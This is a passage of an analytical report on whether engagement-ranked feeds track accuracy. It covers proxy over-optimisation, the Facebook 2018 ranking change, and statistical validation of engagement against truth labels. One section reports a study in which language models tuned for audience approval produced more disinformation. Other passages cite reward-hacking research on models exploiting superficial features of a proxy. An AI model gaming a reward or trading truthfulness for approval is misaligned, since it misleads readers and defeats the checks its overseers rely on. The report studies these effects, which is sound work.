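| 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
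| 0.5 | +0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.12 | −0.33 |

The score increases with accuracy when r is below 0.75 and decreases with accuracy when r is above 0.75. In every row, readers still prefer the more accurate of two equally heated posts. An experiment that varied accuracy and kept heat constant would therefore find that accuracy raises the score, even where the most accurate posts on the platform rank lowest.

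Posters can move a platform to a lower row of this table by adding heat to less accurate posts. Suppose accuracy and heat are unrelated at first. A post that is one unit less accurate loses 0.6 points, which an extra 0.75 units of heat would offset. If posters add that much heat for every unit of accuracy their posts lack, the score no longer distinguishes accurate posts from inaccurate ones. If they add a full unit of heat instead, the score falls by 0.2 for each additional unit of accuracy.

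This reversal requires some posters to add more heat than others, because equal amounts would raise all scores together and leave the order unchanged. People who make things up probably find it easier to add heat, since they can choose the most upsetting version of a story, while someone reporting a water test is limited to the result. But accurate news can be infuriating too, and how r differs between real platforms is an empirical question.

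### Attributes outside the proxy

Optimisation can also do harm when nobody posts anything false. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a feed whose designer values four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The feed's total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, so the model caps the sum of the squares:

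a² + b² + c² + d² ≤ 100

The total is highest, at 20, when the feed puts equal effort into all four attributes, giving each a value of 5. But diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The feed starts out chronological or random, with plenty of diversity and well-being. The table shows one possible path, using invented starting values and assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

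| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising the proxy helps, because the feed had given too little weight to revenue and engagement quality. After the second row, each further gain in the proxy does more harm than good. In the last step, the proxy rises by only 1%, while diversity and well-being fall to zero.

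The result assumes that more of each attribute is always better, that the attributes compete for a fixed budget, and that the designer never revises the proxy while the system pushes it to its maximum. With a floor of zero, the total can't end below 14.1, so a feed that started at 12 would still finish better off. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and the measured ones can't make up for the loss, total value eventually drops below any given level, whatever the starting point.

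Accuracy would act like another omitted attribute if increasing it reduced engagement, though it isn't one of their four. This trade-off wouldn't arise if accurate posts could be just as engaging as false ones.

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) also finds that pursuing the last bit of engagement can greatly reduce users' utility, meaning how much they enjoy what they choose. In its model, a platform recommends two items at a time. If few enough users love niche items, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing those items. Trying a niche item on each user first, and continuing only with users who seem to like it, lowers a patient platform's engagement by 0.12% and raises users' utility by 53.4%. For a platform that cares only about the present, engagement falls by 10.6% and utility rises by 29.3%. Because utility here doesn't measure accuracy,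 these figures don't show that a platform could improve accuracy with as little loss of engagement.

### How far a proxy can be pushed

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation using reward models, which are programs trained to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. A large "gold" reward model stood in for people, and its rating of an answer counted as the true score. The researchers trained smaller reward models as proxies, using up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. In one version of the experiment, a chatbot wrote n answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the answer with the highest proxy score.

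As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the true score rose, levelled off and then fell. This formula fits the curve for the true score:

true score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the chatbot's usual ones. It grows slowly, from about 2.4 at n = 1,000 to 3.2 at n = 60,000. The constant α describes the initial gain and β the damage that builds up later, so the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and proxies trained on more data also did better. Gao and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the proxy's failure at extreme values. They didn't expect gaming, because the models of the time weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy.

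Those models were from the GPT-3 generation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a closely related formula from the same study, originally fitted to reinforcement learning, also describes training methods with no separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same sequence in current systems, where a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training but later depends mostly on superficial features.

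*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) showing that the true score doesn't always rise and then fall as a proxy is optimised. It can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still puts them in the right order. Errors matter when they favour particular kinds of answer.

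According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on whether extreme values are more common in the target (here, accuracy) or in the error of the proxy (here, engagement). If they are more common in the target, optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. This is a bad sign for accuracy, because a post can't be more than completely accurate, while its appeal can be many times the average. If appeal had nothing to do with accuracy, the very top posts would be about as accurate as any others. They would be less accurate if the most appealing posts were disproportionately false.

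Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their proxies learned from up to 300,000 choices by a much larger gold model. The achievable gain in true score grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of choices in the training data and K, which equals d², is the amount of optimisation allowed. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. Going from 300,000 choices to 3 million raises the limit on the gain by about 9%.

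Putting the best of 1,500 candidates first in a feed is much like the researchers' method of keeping the best of n answers, but the two proxies fail for different reasons. Gao's proxies were rough copies of the true score and improved with more data. A feed's model predicts reactions, and even perfect predictions of reactions wouldn't measure accuracy. Aouad and colleagues' rule also assumes that the training data comes from the true target. A platform may have billions of recorded clicks, but clicks don't show whether content is true, so in this sense its M could be close to zero.

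Feeds also select from posts that people have already written, whereas training changes what a language model writes. In the short run, a feed can't show anything more extreme than its pool contains. The values of α and β from these experiments therefore don't carry over to feeds. But the experiments show that a proxy's performance under weak selection is a poor guide to its performance under strong selection, and this applies to feeds too.

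### When extreme users do most of the liking

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, model a feed in which misinformation arises from ordinary behaviour. The true answer to some question is a point on a line, and users' beliefs and news articles are both scattered around it in bell curves. Each user clicks on one article, favouring those near the top of the list and, in most cases, those on the user's own side. After reading the article, the user may "highlight" it (like or share it) if it is close enough to what they already believe. A click adds 1 to an article's popularity, a highlight adds a further η, and the feed ranks articles by popularity.

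Misinformation in this model is the average distance between the truth and the articles people click on. In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation, the gap between what the two sides read, from 1.8 to 2.8. Germano and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a higher η always increases engagement, misinformation and polarisation. A platform that wants engagement therefore has a reason to choose a high η.

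The result depends on the assumption that people with extreme beliefs highlight more. In the simplest version of the model's formula, a user exactly in the centre never highlights anything, while 39% of users one standard deviation away and 86% of users two standard deviations away are willing to highlight. Highlights therefore go to articles that extreme users agree with, and a high η shows those articles to everyone. The result reverses if users at every point on the line are equally willing to highlight. Most users are near the truth, so most highlights then go to articles near the truth, and raising η reduces both misinformation and polarisation.

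Germano and colleagues support their assumption with a 2015 study of 10 million American Facebook users by Bakshy and colleagues. People at the two ideological extremes shared a disproportionate amount of the political and other serious news, but not of the sport and entertainment. Giving sharing the same weight could therefore be harmful for political news but helpful for restaurant reviews.

A more questionable assumption is that the truth lies near the middle, where the two sides divide. This makes "far from the truth" and "extreme" the same thing. On a question where one camp is right, promoting that camp's favourite articles could bring readers closer to the truth. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that the results may change if the truth is far from the dividing point.

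D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), including Germano and Gómez, tested the mechanism on hundreds of paid participants in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. Participants chose from lists of ten news articles, and their clicks and highlights changed the order that later participants saw. More extreme participants did highlight more. When the ranking strongly rewarded highlights and was also personalised by political side, people clicked on more extreme and more polarised articles than under a neutral ranking. The experiment changed the highlight reward and the personalisation together, and only simulations separate their effects. It measured each article's political position but not its accuracy, so it confirms the part of the theory about extremism but does not test the part about misinformation.

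### Facebook's change of weights in 2018

In January 2018, Facebook made a change much like raising η. Its "Meaningful Social Interactions" update gave more weight to shares, reactions and comments and less to passive signals such as clicks. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said at the time that it would give more distribution to news people shared and talked about and less to news they read without discussing.

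Germano and colleagues quote internal Facebook documents, disclosed in 2021, that describe how the update treated public posts, such as those by the *New York Times* or Donald Trump. The system predicted whether a user would reshare a post and how much the user's friends would then react to it, comment on it and reshare it, and it moved posts up the feed based on those predictions. It didn't value whether the user would like the post. A publisher could therefore gain reach by writing posts that people would reshare to get a response from their friends. Germano and colleagues read the whistleblowers' leaks as showing that the update raised engagement and apparently misinformation as well, but they don't report measurements of misinformation before and after it.

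The evidence on political effects comes from surveys instead. The Italian analysis uses 26,558 responses from before and after the update to compare people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't. The share of these internet users who placed themselves outside the political centre rose by about 4.6 percentage points relative to the others, against a base of 36% across the sample. The difference appeared from the third month onwards. In the United States, Facebook users became more likely than users of other social media to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, by about a sixth of a standard deviation.

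The Italian survey didn't ask about Facebook, so internet use is only a rough stand-in for Facebook use. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, and a lasting effect of an online campaign would look the same as an effect of the update. The estimates don't shrink when Germano and colleagues leave out January to March, but this doesn't rule out a campaign effect because the remaining months all follow the election. The update also made the feed more personal, which in the model increases polarisation by itself. These surveys are moderate evidence that the update made some people's politics more extreme, but they contain no information about whether people saw more false posts.

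### What ranking teaches posters

The model treats the supply of articles as fixed. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking has an important effect on that supply. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the content available to everyone gradually changes. This could explain why three months with a different feed barely altered people's attitudes in the 2020 Facebook experiment, even if ranking does serious damage over a decade. Kevin Munger, in the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, goes further and considers the audience's influence on posters by far the largest effect of social media.

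Both are arguments rather than measurements, but they show how the amplification ratio can miss a rise in false content. Suppose 1% of views in the chronological feed and 1.5% in the ranked feed go to false posts. Two years later, after posters have learned what does well, the figures are 2% and 3%. The ratio is still 1.5, although the share of views going to false posts has doubled in both feeds. An audit that compares the two feeds at one time can't detect this, because both draw on the same supply of posts. To detect it, researchers have to track the prevalence of false posts, or the same accounts' posts, over a period when the ranking changes. Even then, another event, such as an election, could have caused the rise.

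Clementson's argument also allows for the supply of posts to improve. Posters learn to produce whatever the ranking favours, so a formula that favoured accurate posts should lead to more of them.

### Language models tuned to win audiences

Software can learn what audiences like much faster than people can. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write social media posts about news articles. For each article, the model wrote two posts, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o mini chose the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning posts. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then checked posts about 1,024 new articles for disinformation, such as a bombing death toll of 80 when the article reported at least 78.

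According to the paper's abstract, a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures come from one model, Qwen, and one training method. Readers preferred the trained Qwen's posts 57.5% of the time, which is 7.5 points above an even split. The table gives the share of posts that contained disinformation.

| Model | Before training | Imitating winners | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
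| Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama produced more disinformation before training than Qwen did after training. Llama's rate fell under both training methods, even though its posts became more popular with the simulated readers. El and Zou report an average increase of 71%, but that figure averages percentage changes, and Qwen's are large because its starting rate was so low. The average rate rose from 4.7% to 5.3% with imitation and to 5.2% with text feedback.

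The other tasks gave more consistent results. Disinformation in election messages rose by 22–27% in relative terms for both models and both methods, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. So training on an audience's approval can increase falsehood as a side effect, but the social media results don't establish that it usually does.

The readers were simulated too, and El and Zou compared the simulated readers' preferences with real people's only for sales pitches. People chose the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). Real followers might punish a post that gets a death toll wrong, or might not notice the error. Both models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. A more capable model might be better at staying accurate while pleasing its readers, or better at embellishing without being detected.

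### Engagement bait and artificial reactions

People have long written posts to get reactions. Engagement bait is a post designed to do this regardless of its content's value, for example by asking readers to pick a side in a pointless quarrel. Ragebait is engagement bait that makes people angry. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reports on research that found X's ranking favours ragebait. Ragebait can be accurate, so this finding is only indirect evidence about whether the ranking favours false content.

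Bait draws reactions from real readers, but other reactions come from accounts that somebody pays or organises to like, reply or share. X's formula uses predicted reactions rather than counts, so bought likes don't add directly to a post's score. They can still distort the ranking if the prediction model learns from them as though they came from ordinary readers.

Bought reactions can also mislead researchers who never see the ranking. Suppose two posts, one true and one false, each get 1,000 views and 20 genuine reactions, and somebody buys 180 more reactions for the false one. The false post then appears ten times as engaging, although readers responded to both equally. A comparison of engagement per follower, like the SIMODS misinformation premium, would include the bought reactions unless the researchers found and removed them.

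Researchers usually look for coordination, because one account's behaviour is rarely conclusive. They compare which posts pairs of accounts react to, and how soon after one another. People don't choose posts at random, so the baseline for this comparison has to allow for each post's popularity, and ideally for shared interests and time zones. If two accounts each liked 100 posts at random out of 10,000, they should have about one in common, and 60 would be extraordinary. If both chose only from the 200 most popular posts, they should have about 50 in common, and 60 would be much less remarkable.

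Comparing many accounts also produces false alarms. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so a pattern that arises by chance in one pair in a million would produce around 50 false alarms. Researchers reduce these by looking for whole clusters of accounts that behave alike and by requiring more than one kind of evidence, such as matching reactions plus either near-identical text or the same account creation date.

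Even a genuine cluster may be innocent, since supporters of a football club or members of a campaign group can react to the same posts within minutes because they agree or follow the same group chat. Bait is similarly hard to detect. Human labellers can mark posts that plainly ask for reactions, but a sincere question and a cynical one may have the same wording.

Outside researchers also see only part of the evidence. Platforms hold login records, device details and sometimes payment records, which can link accounts that look unrelated in public, and some platforms don't show who liked a post. Researchers therefore can't assume that all the reactions left after filtering are genuine. They can recalculate their results without the suspicious accounts, first using a strict definition of coordination and then a loose one. If false posts lose their advantage under either definition, the original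 difference may have come from the coordinated accounts rather than from readers.

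## How can an engagement measure be validated against truth labels?

After removing suspicious reactions from the data, researchers still need truth labels to check whether the remaining ones track accuracy. Comparing posts shows whether those that people react to most are also more accurate. Researchers also need to compare versions of the feed to see whether a change that raises engagement also reduces views of false posts, because a measure that tracks accuracy across posts can still be a bad guide to which version to launch.

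### Drawing and labelling the sample

A validation starts with a written target specific enough that two teams with the same data would calculate the same number. "Accuracy" is too vague, but a team could use the share of main-feed views in France that go to posts that at least two of three fact-checkers rate false. The team should also write down in advance what result would count as failure, because almost any measure looks good on some part of the data.

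The sample should represent what people saw, which can be very different from what people posted. Nine tenths of the X posts that Li and Gao labelled got only 2% of the views, so a simple random sample of 500 would include about 450 of these rarely seen posts. SIMODS avoided this by sampling in proportion to views. A validation also needs extra posts from the very top of the ranking, because a feed that ranks more strongly by engagement will show more posts like those. Researchers can correct for the oversampling by weighting each post by 1 ÷ its chance of selection.

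Unreliable posts may be too rare for simple random sampling. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found links to low-credibility sites in only 0.08% of posts, so 1,000 random posts would contain fewer than one on average. Researchers can use a machine labeller to find likely candidates and sample those more heavily. Ten accounts supplied 62% of the low-credibility links on Bluesky. If their posts appear in both the data used to fit a measure and the data used to test it, the measure may seem to work only because it identifies those accounts. Each account's posts should therefore all go into the same set.

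Labellers should see each post without its reaction counts, its position in the feed or the version of the feed it came from. The bias from visible counts may be small. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) reports an experiment in which engagement counts had no significant effect on how credible people found news headlines. The counts should still be hidden, because doing so takes almost no effort and the participants saw them outside a familiar app, where the numbers may have seemed arbitrary.

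### Association, calibration and errors at the top

A simple measure of association is the probability that a randomly chosen accurate post has a higher engagement score than a randomly chosen false one. At 50%, engagement doesn't help tell accurate posts from false ones. Below 50%, false posts tend to score higher.

Calibration is a stricter test. Researchers use one set of labelled posts to convert engagement scores into a predicted chance that a post is false, then compare the predictions with the labels on other posts. In this invented example, the last two columns are shares of each band's views.

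| Posts by engagement score | Share of all views | Predicted false | Labelled false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 50% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Next 40% | 18% | 3% | 2.8% |
| Next 9% | 40% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Top 1% | 40% | 1.5% | 6% |

For 99% of posts, the predictions are nearly right, and posts with higher engagement are false less often. The top 1% of posts get 40% of the views and are false four times as often as predicted, which makes the prediction for the whole feed too low. The predicted share of views going to false posts is 2.0%, and the labelled share is 3.9%.

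Li and Gao's simulation has a milder version of this problem. Simulated posts averaged 16.0 reactions, which was not significantly different from the real average of 17.9. But the top tenth of posts received 82.5% of simulated views, compared with 98.1% of real ones, so the other nine tenths received about nine times their real share. The match in average reactions is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is accurate for the posts most people see.

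### Topics, languages and later data

Pooling topics can create a misleading association between accuracy and engagement. Suppose sport and health posts get equal numbers of views. In sport, 1% of views go to false posts, and every post gets 30 reactions per 1,000 views. In health, 10% of views go to false posts, which get 15 reactions per 1,000 views, while accurate ones get 10. Across both topics, accurate posts average 20.5 reactions per 1,000 views and false ones 16.4, even though false posts get 50% more reactions per view than accurate ones in health and the same number in sport.

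Researchers should repeat the tests within each topic, language and community, using a separate sample for each. If 3% of views go to false posts, a sample of 500 labelled views will include only about 15 of false posts, which is too few to say much about how they differ from the rest.

The last test uses later data. A team that fits its measure to posts from January to June should apply it unchanged to posts from July onwards. Randomly splitting the January to June posts would be easier but less informative, because both halves would contain the same rumours, kinds of bait and version of the ranking.

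### Why a correlation across posts is not enough

A ranking change affects which posts people see without making any post more accurate. The posts that move up may be quite unlike the average post with the same engagement.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they judge a treatment by a surrogate, a measure that stands in for the outcome they care about, as tumour size can for survival. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. It won approval because patients with more of these irregularities were also more likely to die of heart disease. Follow-up trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

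Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. For a feed, the treatment is a new ranking formula, the surrogate is engagement, and the outcome is the accuracy of what people see.

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a good surrogate. Once the surrogate's value is known, knowing which treatment somebody received should add nothing to a prediction of the outcome:

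P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Here Y is the outcome, S is the surrogate and W is the treatment. Suppose that among posts with 20 to 30 reactions per 1,000 views, 3% of views go to false posts under the old formula and 5% under the new one. Engagement then fails the criterion, because the share of views going to false posts differs between the formulas even among posts with similar engagement.

Passing the criterion doesn't rule out the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out. First, accuracy must never fall as engagement rises. Second, for every engagement threshold, the new formula's picks must be at least as likely as the old one's to exceed it; a higher average isn't enough. Third, among posts with equal engagement, the new formula's picks must be at least as accurate as the old one's. The calibration table above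 violates the first condition, since false posts become more common in the top 1%. A feed could raise average engagement by showing more of those posts, and accuracy would fall even if Prentice's criterion held.

Where nobody can test these conditions, a useful substitute is to ask three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists. The first is whether the treatment could harm the outcome other than through the surrogate. A formula that adds strangers' posts might bring in more rumours at every level of engagement. The second is whether something else explains the link between surrogate and outcome. Established newspapers may have both loyal readers and careful editors, so promoting other posts with loyal readers needn't improve accuracy. The third is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in the same people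 for whom the surrogate matters. A new formula might raise engagement mainly among football fans, while engagement is linked to accuracy only among readers of science news.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that the surrogate paradox can occur even when raising the surrogate is known to improve the outcome on average.

### Ten ranking experiments

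Suppose a platform finds that accurate posts get 25% more reactions per view than false ones, as in the pooled example above. Under its existing ranking formula, 3% of views go to false posts. The platform has also run ten experiments, each comparing a changed formula with the existing one. The table shows the results, which are invented.

| Change to the ranking | Engagement | False share of views (percentage points) |
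|---|---|---|
| More weight on replies | +6% | +0.9 |
| More posts from strangers | +5% | +0.6 |
| More weight on shares | +4% | +0.7 |
| Duplicate posts removed | +3% | −0.2 |
| Newer posts favoured | +2% | +0.2 |
| Fewer posts per author | +1% | −0.1 |
| More video | 0% | +0.1 |
| Clickbait demoted | −1% | −0.3 |
| Fact-checked falsehoods demoted | −2% | −0.5 |
| Less weight on replies | −3% | −0.4 |

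Across the ten experiments, engagement and false views had a correlation of 0.89, and each extra 1% of engagement went with about 0.14 points more false views. It can still be true that accurate posts do better on average, perhaps because many come from popular news accounts, which already ranked high. Putting more weight on replies instead promoted posts people were arguing about.

If the platform launched every change that raised engagement, four of the six it launched would send a larger share of views to false posts. A change's effect on the labelled share of false views should decide whether it is acceptable, and engagement can then help to choose among the acceptable changes. Removing duplicates and limiting posts per author do well on both measures. Demoting clickbait improves accuracy but lowers engagement, and no validation can establish whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

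An average effect can hide harm to a minority. If a change lowers the false share by 0.1 points for 95% of users and raises it by 1.5 points for the other 5%, the average still falls slightly. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues similarly note that the risk of a surrogate paradox may differ between groups of patients. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), statisticians have bounded the proportion of individuals for whom a good surrogate result could mask harm.

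By the sample-size formula given earlier, distinguishing a false share of 3.2% from one of 3.0% takes about 118,000 labelled views for each version of the feed. A platform can reduce this number by labelling only the views that differ between versions. Suppose it calculates both versions for the same users at the same moment, and they agree on 90% of views, which therefore cancel out. If 5% of the views that the new formula adds are false, and 3% of those it drops are, the overall false share rises by 10% × (5% − 3%) = 0.2 points. About 1,500 labels on the added views and 1,500 on the dropped ones would usually detect that. This method measures only the immediate change in what the formula selects, and would miss any later change in what people follow or post.

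### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Platforms have a lot of experience with proxies for slow outcomes, such as whether people will still use an app in six months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most were not very worried that short-term and long-term effects would point in opposite directions. At Netflix, for instance, an analysis of 200 tests found that launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of cases.

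The experts did name some exceptions, including changes to signals of content quality. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality terms. Their impressions were up by about 0.4% after a month, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's by three months. Both experiments tracked later activity rather than truth, but measures against misinformation are also changes to content quality, so they belong to the category in which the experts trust short-term engagement least.

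A formal method for choosing proxies comes from Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*. They score each proxy by how well its measured effect in a new experiment should track the true effect on the target:

proxy quality = r ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

Here r is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and on the target. Noise is the variance caused by chance in a single experiment, and signal is the variance in the true effect on the proxy between experiments. Suppose a measure based on expert labels has r = 0.8 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 15, while a measure of complaints has r = 0.4 and a ratio of 0.44. The label measure scores 0.8 ÷ √(1 + 15) = 0.20, and the complaint measure scores 0.33. With ten times as many users and labels, the noise falls to a tenth and the scores become 0.51 and 0.39, so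 the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment.

Tripuraneni and colleagues applied their method to 307 experiments on an industrial recommendation system. Their weighted combination of three metrics had a proxy quality of 0.30 on experiments not used to choose the weights, compared with 0.03 to 0.26 for the individual metrics. Under the model's assumptions, 0.30 means that the proxy and the target move in the same direction only about 60% of the time. (That includes the many experiments with effects close to zero, where the direction hardly matters.)

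The method assumes that a new experiment comes from the same population as the old ones. This assumption can fail when people target the proxy. One expert in the workshop described a platform that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and then sends everybody a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts much about activity on day 60. The archive of past experiments may also be unrepresentative, because companies usually stop experiments with very large effects early.

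Chance can also make a proxy look better than it is. If the group given a new formula has, by chance, more fans of a rumour account, both its engagement and its false views will be higher, even if the formula has no effect. The remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the effect on engagement in one half and the effect on accuracy in the other. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, tried such splits on 262 experiments with a retailer's slow measure of customer value as the target. The simplest way of choosing proxies appeared to gain 0.562 when the same customers' data were used to make the decision and measure its benefit, but 0.249 when the data came from separate customers.

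Some platforms instead estimate the shared chance error and subtract it. Provenzano found that this made the ranking of 69 candidate proxies worse, because the error came from customers' habits, which carried useful information about which proxies were good. That finding may not apply to accuracy. In the ten invented experiments, engagement is positively correlated with accuracy across posts but negatively correlated with it across ranking changes. If users' habits mislead in the same way, the shared error would favour the wrong proxies, and removing it should help. A few experiments also dominated Provenzano's archive, so for a typical candidate it held only about as much information as ten experiments, much less than its size suggests.

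### Predicting accuracy from several reactions

Few archives contain truth labels, but researchers can learn how reactions relate to accuracy in one labelled dataset and apply that relation to an experiment without labels. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *The Surrogate Index* for economic outcomes that take a long time to observe. They tested it on a job-training programme in California, where employment and earnings in the first six quarters were enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

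The simplest version of the method multiplies the experiment's effect on each reaction by that reaction's coefficient in the labelled data and adds the results. Suppose posts with one more like per 100 views are 0.3 percentage points less likely to be false, and posts with one more reply per 100 views are 0.5 points more likely to be false. If a new ranking formula raises likes by 1 and replies by 2 per 100 views, the predicted change in the false share is −0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = +0.7 points.

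The prediction depends on three assumptions. First, the groups in the experiment must differ systematically only in the formula, which random assignment ensures. Second, the reactions must satisfy Prentice's criterion, which means that they capture the formula's entire effect on accuracy. Third, reactions must be related to accuracy in the same way in the labelled data as in the experiment. Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising in which the third assumption fails. If clicks predicted purchases when the advertisements were informative, they will mispredict purchases for clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in buying. Adding the time spent on the website reduces the error, because clickbait is less likely to raise both clicks and time spent.

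A platform can't test the assumptions with these two datasets alone. It eventually has to collect data on the real outcome. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers waited for 18 months of revenue data and found that, after the first month, estimates from the surrogate index were indistinguishable from the real effect.

Another study found worse results. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) used an email experiment with 64,000 customers to compare a surrogate index with the real effect on purchases. The index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the real effect only 7.2% of the time. A check designed to detect the problem did so in just 11% of random splits of the data. The check did detect the problem in another dataset, which had nearly 14 million users.

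Chen recommends prediction-powered inference as the main analysis, with the surrogate index as a secondary check. For a feed, reactions would replace the machine labels in the earlier example of this method. The method suits truth labels well because researchers can randomly choose which posts to label, while a company waiting for purchases gets the earliest customers' results first. But false posts are rare, and rarity weakens this method too. In a sample of 30,000 users with few purchases, its nominal 95% intervals contained the real effect 85% of the time. A test of a feed therefore needs enough labels overall and enough labelled false posts in each group.

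### One trusted signal

Milli and colleagues used almost no labels to model how much users valued Twitter's notifications. Their one trusted signal was the "See less often" button, which they call an anchor.

This example uses invented numbers to show how an anchor works. Twitter's algorithm picks 100,000 notifications, and the model starts by assuming that users value half of them. Twitter also sends some notifications at random. The model assumes that users value none of these, and users open 20% of them. At that rate, users should open about 10,000 of the 50,000 unvalued notifications that the algorithm picked. Users press "See less often" on 1,000 of the algorithm's notifications after opening them. The model assumes that users never press the button on a notification they value, so all 1,000 presses are on the 10,000 unvalued notifications they opened, a rate of 10%.

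The 10% rate can be used to estimate how often other reactions indicate value. Suppose users reply to 5,000 notifications and press the button on 50 of those. If they press it on 10% of the notifications they don't value, they didn't value about 500 of the 5,000 and valued the other 4,500, so a reply indicates about a 90% chance of value. In the real data, the estimate was 93% for a reply and 65% for a click.

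If a model leaves out a connection between reactions, a click can look like evidence against value. People usually open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. When the model ignored this, it estimated only a 32% chance that a user valued a notification they clicked, below the 50% starting point. The results also depend on the assumption that nobody values a random notification, and Milli and colleagues describe that part of the method as a rough estimate that needs care.

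A platform could try the same method for accuracy, with a displayed Community Note as the anchor, but several assumptions would fail. The model assumes that the anchor is never wrong, and notes sometimes are, though this assumption is easy to change. The method also requires that the anchor not affect the other reactions. Notes reduce later reposts, so the platform would have to count only reactions from before the note appeared. Widely viewed posts are also more likely to get a note, and a model that ignored this would treat popularity as a sign of falsehood, much as it misread clicks.

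Milli and colleagues list five kinds of evidence that a measure is valid: whether the available reactions can capture the target, whether people react for the reasons the model assumes, whether the results fit together sensibly, whether they agree with other measures, and what happens when a platform uses the measure. The Twitter study examined only how well the results fit together. For accuracy, agreement with truth labels from a random sample is the most important of the five, so an anchor reduces the number of labels needed but can't replace them.

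### Monitoring after launch

Launching a new ranking formula can undermine the validation that justified it, because posters adapt to the formula. The platform should keep a small random group of users on the old formula, as Twitter did. Facebook's experience with quality terms is a reason to keep that group for years. If the company keeps changing the main feed during that time, as companies often do, the difference between the groups measures the combined effect of all the changes.

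When posters adapt, false posts can become more common in both groups' feeds, and comparing the groups with each other can miss that increase. The platform should therefore also compare the share of posts labelled false in each group's feeds with that group's share before the launch.

Labellers should rate a new random sample of posts at fixed intervals, say monthly. Mixing in some posts labelled in earlier months, without telling the labellers, would show whether their standards have shifted.

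The platform also needs to write a stopping rule before launch for when engagement and the labels diverge. Even if nothing is wrong, testing twelve independent monthly samples at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Chen similarly warns against stopping an experiment at the first significant result, and mentions versions of prediction-powered inference that remain valid no matter how often someone checks the results.

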